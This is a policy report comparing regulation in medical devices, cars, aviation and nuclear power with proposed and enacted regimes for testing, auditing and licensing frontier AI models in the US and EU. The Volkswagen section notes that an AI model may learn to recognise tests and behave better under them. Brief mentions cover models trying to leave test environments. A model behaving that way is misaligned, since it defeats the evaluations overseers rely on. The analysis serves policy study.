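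Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, identified 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received the CE mark between 2005 and 2010, then searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016. Of the 232 devices approved first in Europe, 62 (27%) had an alert or recall, compared with 11 (14%) of the 77 approved first in the United States. After the researchers controlled for time, device type, approval route and company size, alerts and recalls occurred at 2.9 times the rate among the Europe-first devices (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). The interval is wide because there were few alerts and recalls, particularly among the US-first devices.

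Weaker European checks are only one possible explanation. Every device in the study had a CE mark, so all 77 of the US-first devices had passed both systems. Of the 232 Europe-first devices, 129 also gained American approval and 103 did not. Hwang and colleagues included a separate term in their model for the Europe-only devices, but this can't fully correct for manufacturers choosing where to apply first. A manufacturer with thin evidence has a good reason to start where the evidence matters less.

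Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* points out that recalls depend on people reporting problems and that widely used devices generate more reports. Bayer withdrew Essure, a sterilisation implant that had raised major safety concerns, without a formal recall. In a study that counts recalls, like Hwang's, Essure would have looked safer than a pacemaker promptly recalled over a loose screw.

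Other research does little to settle the question. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?*, a 2012 review, found only one report that directly compared recalls in the two systems, and the device industry's trade association had paid for it. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (2025) found that studies comparing the FDA's stricter and lighter approval routes gave inconsistent results. If stricter approval reliably led to fewer recalls, those studies should have shown it too. Hwang's result is therefore moderate evidence that the European route let through more faulty devices, but weak evidence about how much stricter checks would have helped.

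The lighter American route, 510(k), lets a manufacturer show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. About 40% of the US-approved devices in Hwang's study took this route, according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*. Each approval can shift the baseline for the next, as can also happen with marginal-risk tests for AI models.

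Europe's approach did get new devices to patients sooner, by a median of three years for those that needed a new full approval in the United States. The benefit may have been smaller than this suggests. Hwang told TCTMD that European doctors tended to wait for clinical trial results before using a device widely.

Much of this uncertainty comes from secrecy. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, could not find out what clinical data the notified bodies had relied on, so they used Austrian assessments from around the same time instead. Other researchers asked the makers of 192 devices that had been the subject of British safety alerts for the evidence behind the devices' approval, and four supplied it. A stricter EU regulation has applied since May 2021. Certifying AI models without publishing the evidence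 would create the same difficulty, because outsiders could not later work out which certifiers had done a good job.

### Cars, self-certification and Volkswagen

In the United States, car manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards and need no safety approval before selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration then buys some cars from dealers, tests them, and can order a recall. The EU requires type approval, in which a national authority approves each model before it goes on sale. A designated laboratory tests sample cars or watches the manufacturer test them, and approval in one member state is valid in all the others.

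Neither system is clearly safer. The American agency doesn't approve cars before sale, but it estimated in 2015 that seat belts, airbags and other technologies linked to its standards had saved more than 600,000 lives since 1960. That same year, Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan and colleagues compared American and European crash records. They found that cars built to European rules protected people better in frontal and side crashes, while cars built to American rules did better in rollovers. For cars, the strictness of the standards probably matters more than who checks compliance beforehand, at least where the government can find the manufacturer and force it to repair the cars it has sold.

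Even in the United States, a manufacturer needs an exhaust emissions certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a model. The EPA relies largely on the manufacturer's own laboratory tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars had the necessary approvals in both America and Europe, but they contained software that detected laboratory tests from signals such as speed and the position of the steering wheel. The software let the emission controls work properly during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen put the software in about 11 million cars. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the excess pollution the cars had emitted in the United States up to that year would cause about 59 early deaths there.

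Neither approval system found the fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to put portable measuring equipment in diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen model exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly kept within it. California's air regulator then ran its own tests. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a fix that did not work. Regulators then threatened to withhold approval for its next year's models, which led the company to admit the deception in September 2015.

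The EU added road tests in 2017. Since 2020 the European Commission has also been able to test cars already on the market and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules.

Volkswagen's engineers had to write their software on purpose, but an AI model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it. Publishing a model's weights makes this kind of cheating easier to catch in one way. The West Virginia engineers did not need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone could get a car and drive it. Anyone can likewise download an open-weight model and test it under conditions the developer did not choose. With a closed model, outsiders send requests to the developer's computers, and the developer could in principle give known testers a better-behaved version than its customers get. Testers can reduce this risk by buying access anonymously.

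### Nuclear power and inspection by fellow operators

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the American companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. INPO still sends a team, including experienced staff from other plants, to each plant about every two years. The team watches people work, reviews maintenance and training, and compares the plant with the best in the industry rather than with the legal minimum. INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5 and keeps its report confidential, but the companies' chief executives hear about one another's results at an annual meeting.

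Operators accepted this mainly because, after Three Mile Island, each company believed that another serious accident at any plant could close the whole industry. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. The companies also insured their plants through a mutual insurer that required INPO membership and considered the grades when setting premiums. Most of them sold electricity in separate regions, so they could help each other run reactors better without losing customers. And the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, could close a plant if INPO's advice had no effect.

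INPO needed the threat of closure to get enough change at Peach Bottom, also in Pennsylvania. It had criticised the plant's management for years with too little effect. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board bluntly that corporate management was the problem, and the company's top executives left the following year.

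Meltdowns are too rare to measure INPO's effect, so the industry tracks milder warning signs, including how often a reactor shuts itself down unexpectedly. These shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. The federal regulator was also tightening its rules during those years, so INPO can't be credited with all of the improvement. Peer review can also miss serious faults. INPO and the federal inspectors both missed the damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure.

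### Which of the same conditions hold for AI

All four industries can measure at least some of their failures. A crash is obvious, a laboratory can measure exhaust gases, and a plant can count its emergency shutdowns. AI failures can be measured only in part. A tester can run the same model thousands of times without hurting anyone, which an engineer can't do with an aeroplane. But the failures that worry governments most are rare, and testing is a weak way to rule out rare events. If a model fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A thousand runs without a failure therefore leave open a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which could mean up to 3,000 failures a day for a model that does a million tasks a day. The rate could be higher still if the tests don't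 resemble real use.

Aircraft manufacturers have the same difficulty with rare failures, so they analyse how each component can fail and use records from decades of flying. AI developers can't yet analyse a model's components in that way. They could copy the nuclear industry and count warning signs, such as a model's attempts to leave its test environment. They would first need a shared definition of what to count, which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute did not have when they reviewed their test runs in 2026.

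AI is further behind in accident investigation. After each MAX crash, public investigators from the country where it happened examined the flight data and published their findings. The FAA also invited foreign regulators to review its own work. AI has no investigative body with a comparably established role. Much of what the public knows about the AI incidents of 2026 comes from the organisations whose tests went wrong. An official investigator could require the developer of a closed model to keep its records and hand them over. When an open-weight model runs on a private computer, there may be no records, or only the user may have them. An investigator would often have to start from the damage and might never identify the model.

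Certification also works best when the product stays the same. An aircraft type certificate normally lasts indefinitely, but the manufacturer needs approval to change the design. Even so, it can be hard to tell what effect a change had. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* describes a heart pump whose maker got approval in 2010 to redesign a part that protects a tube from bending. What appears to be the same part led to a recall in 2012, but the FDA's database does not record whether the redesign was the cause. AI products change much faster. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that they lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. This would work for a closed model, because the developer knows when it has changed the model, but not for copies of an open model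 that other people have altered.

Aviation, car and device regulators can also act after a product is on sale. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, later than other countries, but it then kept the aircraft grounded in the US for 20 months while Boeing fixed them. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it just as quickly, but nobody can withdraw published weights. American car regulation, which trusts the manufacturer at first and relies on recalls to correct its mistakes, is therefore a bad example to follow for the most capable open models. A regulator has good reason to demand more evidence before those models are released.

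The remaining condition is a public authority that knows enough to supervise whoever does the checking. The FAA lost that ability in the case of MCAS, while INPO benefited from the backing of a regulator that could close plants. Britain and the United States have part of what is needed for AI. Their government institutes can test models themselves, as they did with Kimi K3, but supervising private auditors takes different powers and probably many more people. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, with the government approving its standards. The auditing techniques are not ready either. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company they are examining. According to the paper, the top two levels are not feasible yet.

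## Choosing a regime: voluntary tests, mandatory audits or approval before release

A government that wants outside checks on AI models has to decide who must take part, when the checks happen, and what happens after a bad result. A regime's name does not reliably show what the government decided. For example, the United States calls its present scheme voluntary, yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department in effect took two models off the market.

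| Regime | Who must act | When | What follows from a bad result | Open and closed alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Nobody, though developers may offer a model | Shortly before release | Nothing, on paper | Not in the US scheme as officials presented it in August 2026 |
| Mandatory audit | Larger developers | On a fixed cycle, mostly after release | Publicity, orders to comply, fines | Usually, in who is covered |
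| Auditors first | Auditors | Before audits become compulsory | Little for the developer | Yes, but with little effect on either |
| Approval before release | The developer and the approving body | Before release | The model stays unreleased | Depends on the law |
| Self-regulation | Members of an industry body | Continuously | Fines or expulsion | Only if open-weight developers have to join |

### Voluntary testing under the June 2026 order

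The American scheme rests on the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified measure of a model's hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". In the same 60 days, they had to design a framework through which a developer could ask whether its model qualified and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The developer and the government would choose those partners together. A draft from May had allowed the government up to 90 days of access, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*.

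The order has two large gaps. Its benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus would not qualify on that ground. It also attaches no consequence to a bad result. The same section states that it does not create any mandatory licence or clearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models, so the order would not stop a developer from releasing a model right after an alarming result.

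The order does not distinguish open from closed models. The distinction comes from the framework, which officials previewed to selected companies on 4 August but did not publish. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. A model under review would sit in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and few employees would have access to it. An open-weight developer could also meet those conditions until it published the weights.

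The usual explanation for leaving out open models applies only to Chinese laboratories, which Washington cannot expect to cooperate with a voluntary scheme. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios. He may be right about those models' developers, Moonshot and Alibaba, but American open-weight developers such as Nvidia were also excluded, and they could cooperate as easily as OpenAI does. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive met President Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the preview. The timing is no evidence that he influenced the exemption, but outsiders can't check whether he did because the government has kept the rule secret.

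The exemption may also be temporary. Officials told companies at the preview that they were considering adding open models. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that by 13 August the White House was preparing to do so. Two months later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the framework's coverage among the things the public did not know. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but in early November the administration declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. As of December 2026, the reported exclusion is the last confirmed position, and it may be out of date.

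Some of this secrecy is sensible, because developers who knew the exact test questions could train their models to do well on them. But keeping the procedure secret is much harder to defend. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". A company that doesn't know what counts as state of the art can't tell whether it should ask for a review. Open-source developers were at a greater disadvantage than most, because officials largely left them out of the preview (Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

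Voluntary testing has advantages. The government had something to show companies about two months after the order, without a new law. The NSA knows things about cyberattacks that no private auditor does. A developer that has agreed to a test has little reason to challenge it in court. The scheme is a reasonable way for officials to learn how to test models, but it can't hold a reluctant developer to a standard.

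### When a voluntary scheme works like a licence

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that the scheme is no longer voluntary in practice. Ten days after the order disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said publicly that it had planned a wider launch and had limited it at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for general release.

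The controls on Anthropic lasted nearly three weeks. The government lifted them after the company agreed to additional safeguards, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a Foreign Policy in Focus essay. The essay treats the reversal as evidence that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. The restriction may instead have worked, since the government wanted more safeguards and got them.

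The phrase "licensing in practice" seems fair for June and July, because two leading developers could not sell their newest models widely until officials agreed, much as if they had needed a licence. But two cases are a small basis for calling this a system, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the treatment of Anthropic affected OpenAI's decision. The process also lacked the features that make licensing tolerable: published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal. Within a week of the order, Heath (2026) had warned in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that it relied on broad executive discretion and was meant to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

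To illustrate the political danger, Conner imagines an administration giving one party's national committee early access before an election but not the other's, or delaying a company while approving a rival in which the president's family has invested. He offers no evidence that either has happened. He also accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he objects that the public would have no way to tell a legitimate decision from a corrupt one.

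Export controls also affect open and closed models very differently. A developer that receives a letter can cut off access to a hosted model, although Khawam points to the question of whether providing that access is legally an export. The same letter has almost no effect once the weights are published. An improvised licence of this kind is therefore strictest on the models that are easiest to withdraw.

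### Mandatory audits in Illinois and in Congress

A legislature can instead require outside audits of developers. Illinois did this with SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and requires audits from January 2028. The delay of about a year and a half gives auditors time to hire and developers time to prepare, but it is several times as long as the four to seven months by which the best open-weight models trailed the frontier in July 2026.

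The most detailed federal version is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. It is worth following step by step because any regime of this type must settle the same procedural questions.

A large frontier developer would have to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk across all its frontier models. The framework would state the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, how the company decides whether to release a model or use it internally, how it protects unpublished weights, and what it does after an incident. A new office in the Commerce Department, led by an under secretary for AI security, would set minimum requirements for these frameworks.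 A company that significantly changed its framework would have 30 days to publish a justification.

For the compliance audit, the developer would hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it had kept to its framework. The auditor could see unredacted records and interview staff. The report would describe any material departures from the framework and assess whether the senior people responsible for the framework had enough authority to apply it. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

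The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO), which would report at least every six months. The IVO would assess whether the developer's framework is adequate and whether the developer monitors and reduces risk well enough. Under the bill, mitigation is adequate if it leaves a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. The IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the wording first.

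The compliance audit and the IVO's assessment can give opposite results. An AI developer could pass the audit but fail the assessment if it set a very high threshold for dangerous biological capability, tested every model against it faithfully, and released one that helps people make weapons. A cautious developer could pass the assessment but fail the audit because it missed one of its own demanding deadlines.

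If a developer received an IVO's report listing deficiencies on 1 March, it would have until 15 March to tell the IVO in writing what it had done or intended to do about them. The IVO would have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that was adequate. By 31 March the developer would have to send the government its framework, a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion.

**Supplemental reports.** If the IVO learned something that undermined its last report, such as a new capability or a misleading statement by the developer, it would have to tell the government and the company within seven days instead of waiting for the next six-monthly report. A faster round of replies would follow. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

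An IVO could refer violations of the verification rules to the US attorney general and to state attorneys general who had opted in. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could consider an emergency order.

The bill would enforce a developer's own framework more strictly than an IVO's recommendations. Complying with the published framework would be a legal duty, so a developer that broke its own rules could face a court order and a fine of up to $1 million a day for each violation. No similar clause directly requires a developer to carry out an IVO's recommendations. It must reply to them and report the IVO's opinion of its reply, but an unfavourable opinion would not in itself stop a release or trigger a fine. The under secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action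 becomes mandatory, and much of the bill's force would depend on them. Without strong rules, a company could reduce its risk of penalties by promising little. Developers too small to need an IVO would have even more reason to do this, since nobody outside the government would regularly check whether their promises were adequate.

The bill's text treats open and closed models alike. It counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to others to use, modify or copy, which covers both selling access and publishing weights. It also accounts for the change in risk when weights are published, listing "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification that can call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that had sold access to a model for six months and then decided to publish it would have to report on the risks again.

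The timing still protects the public better from closed models than from open-weight ones. The new report could appear at the same time as the weights, and the IVO's next regular assessment might come six months later. If that assessment found that users could easily train away the model's refusals, nobody could retrieve the copies. With a closed model, the developer could strengthen its filters the same day. Regular audits work well for checking a company's habits, which change slowly, but poorly for checking a release of weights, which can't be reversed.

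The bill would also take time to work. If Congress passed a similar law early in 2027, the compliance audits would begin early in 2028. The IVO requirement would start a year after the government licensed the first organisation with room for a client, probably not before the second half of 2028. But the rules would be public, made through notice and comment, and subject to review by judges, which is a large improvement on a secret framework. The bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A future commerce secretary could not use export controls for that reason, though other national security grounds might remain.

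Companies would have one set of rules instead of many, because the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in matters such as risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reports. This seems clearly to rule out Illinois's audits, although lawyers could argue about whether a duty already in force when Congress acts counts as "new". States would keep their general laws, their rules for protecting children and their control over what they buy. People who doubt the federal government's willingness to enforce the rules have reason to object, since Illinois could no longer make up for weak federal enforcement with its own audits. However, state attorneys general could help enforce the federal duties.

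### Building the auditing profession first

A mandatory audit achieves little if nobody competent is available to do it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise than a company's own staff. It also says that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know is "notoriously difficult". Setting a legal deadline for audits does not remove that difficulty.

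Some state legislators have therefore started with the auditors. California's AB 1405 provides for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers could choose whether to seek a certificate, which would give them more protection in injury lawsuits. Virginia's HB 797 also starts with independent verification organisations.

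A register of auditors is cheap and does little harm if it turns out to be premature. Once there are enough registered auditors, a legislature can require developers to be audited by them. A federal law like the FRONTIER Act would probably leave a register in place, because that bill bars new state obligations on developers and a register places its obligations on auditors. Until audits are required, however, a developer can choose not to have one.

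Protection from lawsuits gives developers a reason to volunteer, but it is riskier because the company benefits as soon as it is certified, while the public benefits only if the certifier was right. A state that offers this protection should at least require certifiers to keep and disclose their evidence so that outsiders can check their decisions, which was not possible with Europe's medical device certifiers.

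The offer is also worth more to a company that sells access to a closed model, because the company knows which version its customers use and can keep the certificate current. With an open-weight model, an injured person's lawyer would ask whether the harm came from the certified file or from an altered copy. Protection that covered only the original would be worth little to the developer, but extending it to every copy would mean certifying models that nobody had examined.

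### Approval before release, in Europe and in American proposals

The EU's AI Act requires approval before release for certain uses of AI, but not for the general-purpose models behind them.

The Act's approval step, conformity assessment, applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, decides who gets credit or operates as a safety component in a machine. Before selling such a system, the provider must show that it meets requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, among other things. The provider then signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and, for many uses, enters the system in an EU database. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

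For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself. An outside notified body is involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already need outside approval under other laws. The EU planned for the main duties to begin in August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the technical standards that companies would use were late.

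A company that builds a hiring tool faces the same conformity assessment whether it starts from Kimi K3 or pays for access to Claude, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover high-risk ones. However, the assessment examines the tool, and the model's own hacking or biological abilities fall mostly under other provisions.

Those provisions do not require approval before release. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and adopt a copyright policy. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Publishing a model's weights exempts its developer from the documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines, and it can require a developer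 to restrict or withdraw a model. Europe's regime for the most capable models therefore resembles supervision more than licensing. A developer can publish weights without waiting for a certificate, and an order to withdraw the model will then help very little.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley have proposed rules closer to licensing in the United States, though none has become law. Their 2023 framework would have an independent body license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they take part in an Energy Department testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations.

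The main advantage of approval before release is that it alone reliably produces a decision while the developer still holds the only copy of the weights. It also puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which can't release the model while questions remain unanswered.

The drawback of approval before release is delay, which matters more in AI than in most industries. If a closed model leads its open rivals by four to seven months, a 30-day review takes up about 14% to 25% of that lead, and the 90 days in the May draft would take up about 43% to 75%. The developer does not lose the whole period, because it can keep improving the model and may have planned some testing anyway. But a rival that the government cannot regulate would not have to wait. Delay also harms people who would have used the model for good, including defenders who need it to repair their software.

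The other worry is political control. An official who can refuse a release can ask for something in return without putting the request in writing. The Center for American Progress fears that an administration might secretly demand changes to what a model will tell people. Narrow written criteria would limit this. If a regulator may refuse a release only when the model gives substantial help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks, it has less room to bargain over the model's political opinions than if it may refuse any release that is against the national interest.

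### Constitutional limits on approval rules

In the United States, requiring approval before release may also raise a legal problem. The First Amendment makes it particularly hard for the government to forbid speech in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. Whether that doctrine applies to AI models depends partly on whether model weights, or the developer's choices in producing them, count as speech.

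In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights are mostly not protected speech. He notes that programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. A person would probably learn little from reading Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters.

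Others focus on the model's output and the people who shaped it. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) relies on the public's right to receive information from any source and on the developer's right to editorial control, which he thinks protects the choice of training data, objectives and guardrails. The Supreme Court recognised this kind of editorial right for social media companies in *Moody v. NetChoice*. An essay in Lawfare, a legal publication, goes further and argues that language models are themselves "pure speech". A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule.

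Another essay there, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, replies that a model's output often isn't a message from anybody. ChatGPT may tell a user that Paul was the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagrees. The essay does not claim that models fall wholly outside the First Amendment, and some regulation of them could still be unconstitutional.

Rozenshtein has the stronger argument about the file itself, but it would be rash to design a regime that depends on judges agreeing. Courts have been sympathetic to people who publish code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint, though the court later withdrew the decision and, after the government relaxed its rules, never issued a final ruling. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear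 whether weights are speech and advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime regardless.

Those protections might resemble the ones the Supreme Court required for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The Court struck down a system in which a cinema needed a state board's permission to show a film. It held that a censor must decide within a short fixed period, must go to court to prevent a showing, and must prove that the film is unprotected. Under similar rules for AI, the regulator might have 30 days to test a model. If it did nothing in that time, the developer could publish. To refuse, it would have to bring its evidence to a judge, who could hear classified parts in private.

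These protections address speed and political control too, so even a country without a First Amendment might want them. But a regulator that must prove its case quickly will sometimes fail to stop a dangerous model because the tests were inconclusive. Congress would also have to pass a law first, because courts have become reluctant to find sweeping economic powers in old statutes and the June order expressly creates no power to license.

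The legal risk is probably higher for open-weight models. A developer that posts weights for everyone to download looks more like a publisher than one that runs a paid service, even if the weights are identical. A rule that applied only to publishing weights would invite that comparison. A rule that limited specified kinds of dangerous help from any model would be easier to defend, because the government could point out that the same limit applies to companies that don't publish their weights.

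Mandatory audits carry less constitutional risk than approval before release because they leave the developer free to release its model. Some risk remains, since the First Amendment also restricts what the government can force companies to disclose. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated hate speech and other contentious content. A duty to report test results on nerve agents is easier to justify than a duty to explain one's views on extremism, so legislators should keep reporting duties close to test results.

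### An industry regulator modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, who has stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*), has proposed a middle course between government licensing and leaving companies to themselves. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers in the United States.

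FINRA is a private nonprofit that brokerage firms fund through fees. It writes rules, examines firms and can fine or expel them. A public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves most of its rules and hears appeals against its punishments. A firm that wants to deal in securities with the American public generally has to join FINRA, so calling this self-regulation is slightly misleading.

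An AI body of this kind would have a steady income from its members, could pay salaries that compete with those at the laboratories, and could update a test without waiting for Congress. A president would find it harder to direct than a government department, though the president would still appoint the leaders of the agency that oversees it. The body could set one limit for open and closed models and examine each type in a suitable way.

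AI developers compete for the same customers, unlike most of the nuclear operators that inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). If developers ran a similar body, they would bring their commercial interests for or against open weights into its committees. They could also face antitrust claims if they agreed among themselves to delay products, though close government supervision would help protect them.

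Membership would have to be compulsory to be worth much, so the idea needs a statute, as licensing does. But there are limits on the power a statute can give a private body. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because Congress may not give a private body government power without review. A private AI regulator that could block a release without government review would face the same objection, so a public official would have to make the final decision. That would again raise concerns about political control, though milder ones, because the official would start from someone else's technical judgment.

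FINRA has power over brokers because they need access to American customers. A foreign laboratory that posts its weights online and sells nothing in the United States doesn't need that access. A similar body for AI could bar its members from hosting or reselling models that had not passed its tests. That rule would apply to American cloud companies if they had to join, but not to a person who downloaded the weights from somewhere else.

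### Using different regimes for different risks

A legislature can use different regimes for different situations. The case for audits is strongest where mistakes are reversible. If an auditor finds that a closed model's developer has weak monitoring, the developer can fix it within a month or so, which is often soon enough. Approval before release is worth its delay and legal risk mainly where a mistake is permanent, as with publishing the weights of a model that has serious biological or cyber capabilities.

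Such a combination would apply the same safety limit to both kinds of release but require proof at different times. Open-weight developers could fairly object that they would have to wait for permission while their closed competitors would not. One answer is to require approval whenever a developer would lose control of a model, whether or not the release is called "open". A company would then also need approval before giving unencrypted weights to a large number of customers, or before running a dangerous model with so few restrictions that recalling it would come too late. Some internal uses, such as OpenAI's tests of the model that broke into Hugging Face, might need approval too.

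The mixture would also limit the legal exposure, since only a few models a year would need a decision in advance and the regulator could concentrate on gathering evidence for those decisions. But it works only if a legislature can define which models need approval. If the threshold is too low, hundreds of harmless releases will have to wait, and each will give officials an opportunity to ask for favours.

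## Deciding which developers and models are covered

A law that sets strict duties for dangerous models and light ones for the rest needs a measurable proxy for danger. American frontier laws mostly rely on the computing power used in training, followed by the developer's revenue. A law could also use development spending, the number of users, or direct measurements of a model's dangerous abilities.

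### The thresholds in three laws

The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The posted text misprints this figure as "10✖26", but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the intended one. The Act's two higher tiers use financial criteria. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same compute figure and a single revenue test. California's and New York's laws do too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU AI Act has no revenue test and much lower compute thresholds, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

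| | FRONTIER Act (bill) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²³: normally a general-purpose model. Over 10²⁵: presumed to pose systemic risk |
| "Large" developer | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Revenue over $500 million | No such tier |
| "Very large" developer | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | No such tier | No such tier |
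| Period for the money | Preceding 36 months, recalculated on the first of each month | Preceding calendar year | None |

Both American texts add in the revenue of affiliated companies.

### Training compute

The number of operations needed to train a typical language model is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³, or 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European threshold for systemic risk but less than a fifth of the American threshold.

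Compute measures the effort that went into a model, which is only loosely related to what the model can do. But a developer knows the figure in advance, so the EU can require it to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, before anyone could test the finished model.

A developer can stay under the training compute threshold by training on the outputs of a stronger model, because neither American definition clearly counts the compute used to train the stronger model. It can also make a model more capable without adding training compute by giving it better tools or more time to work on each answer.

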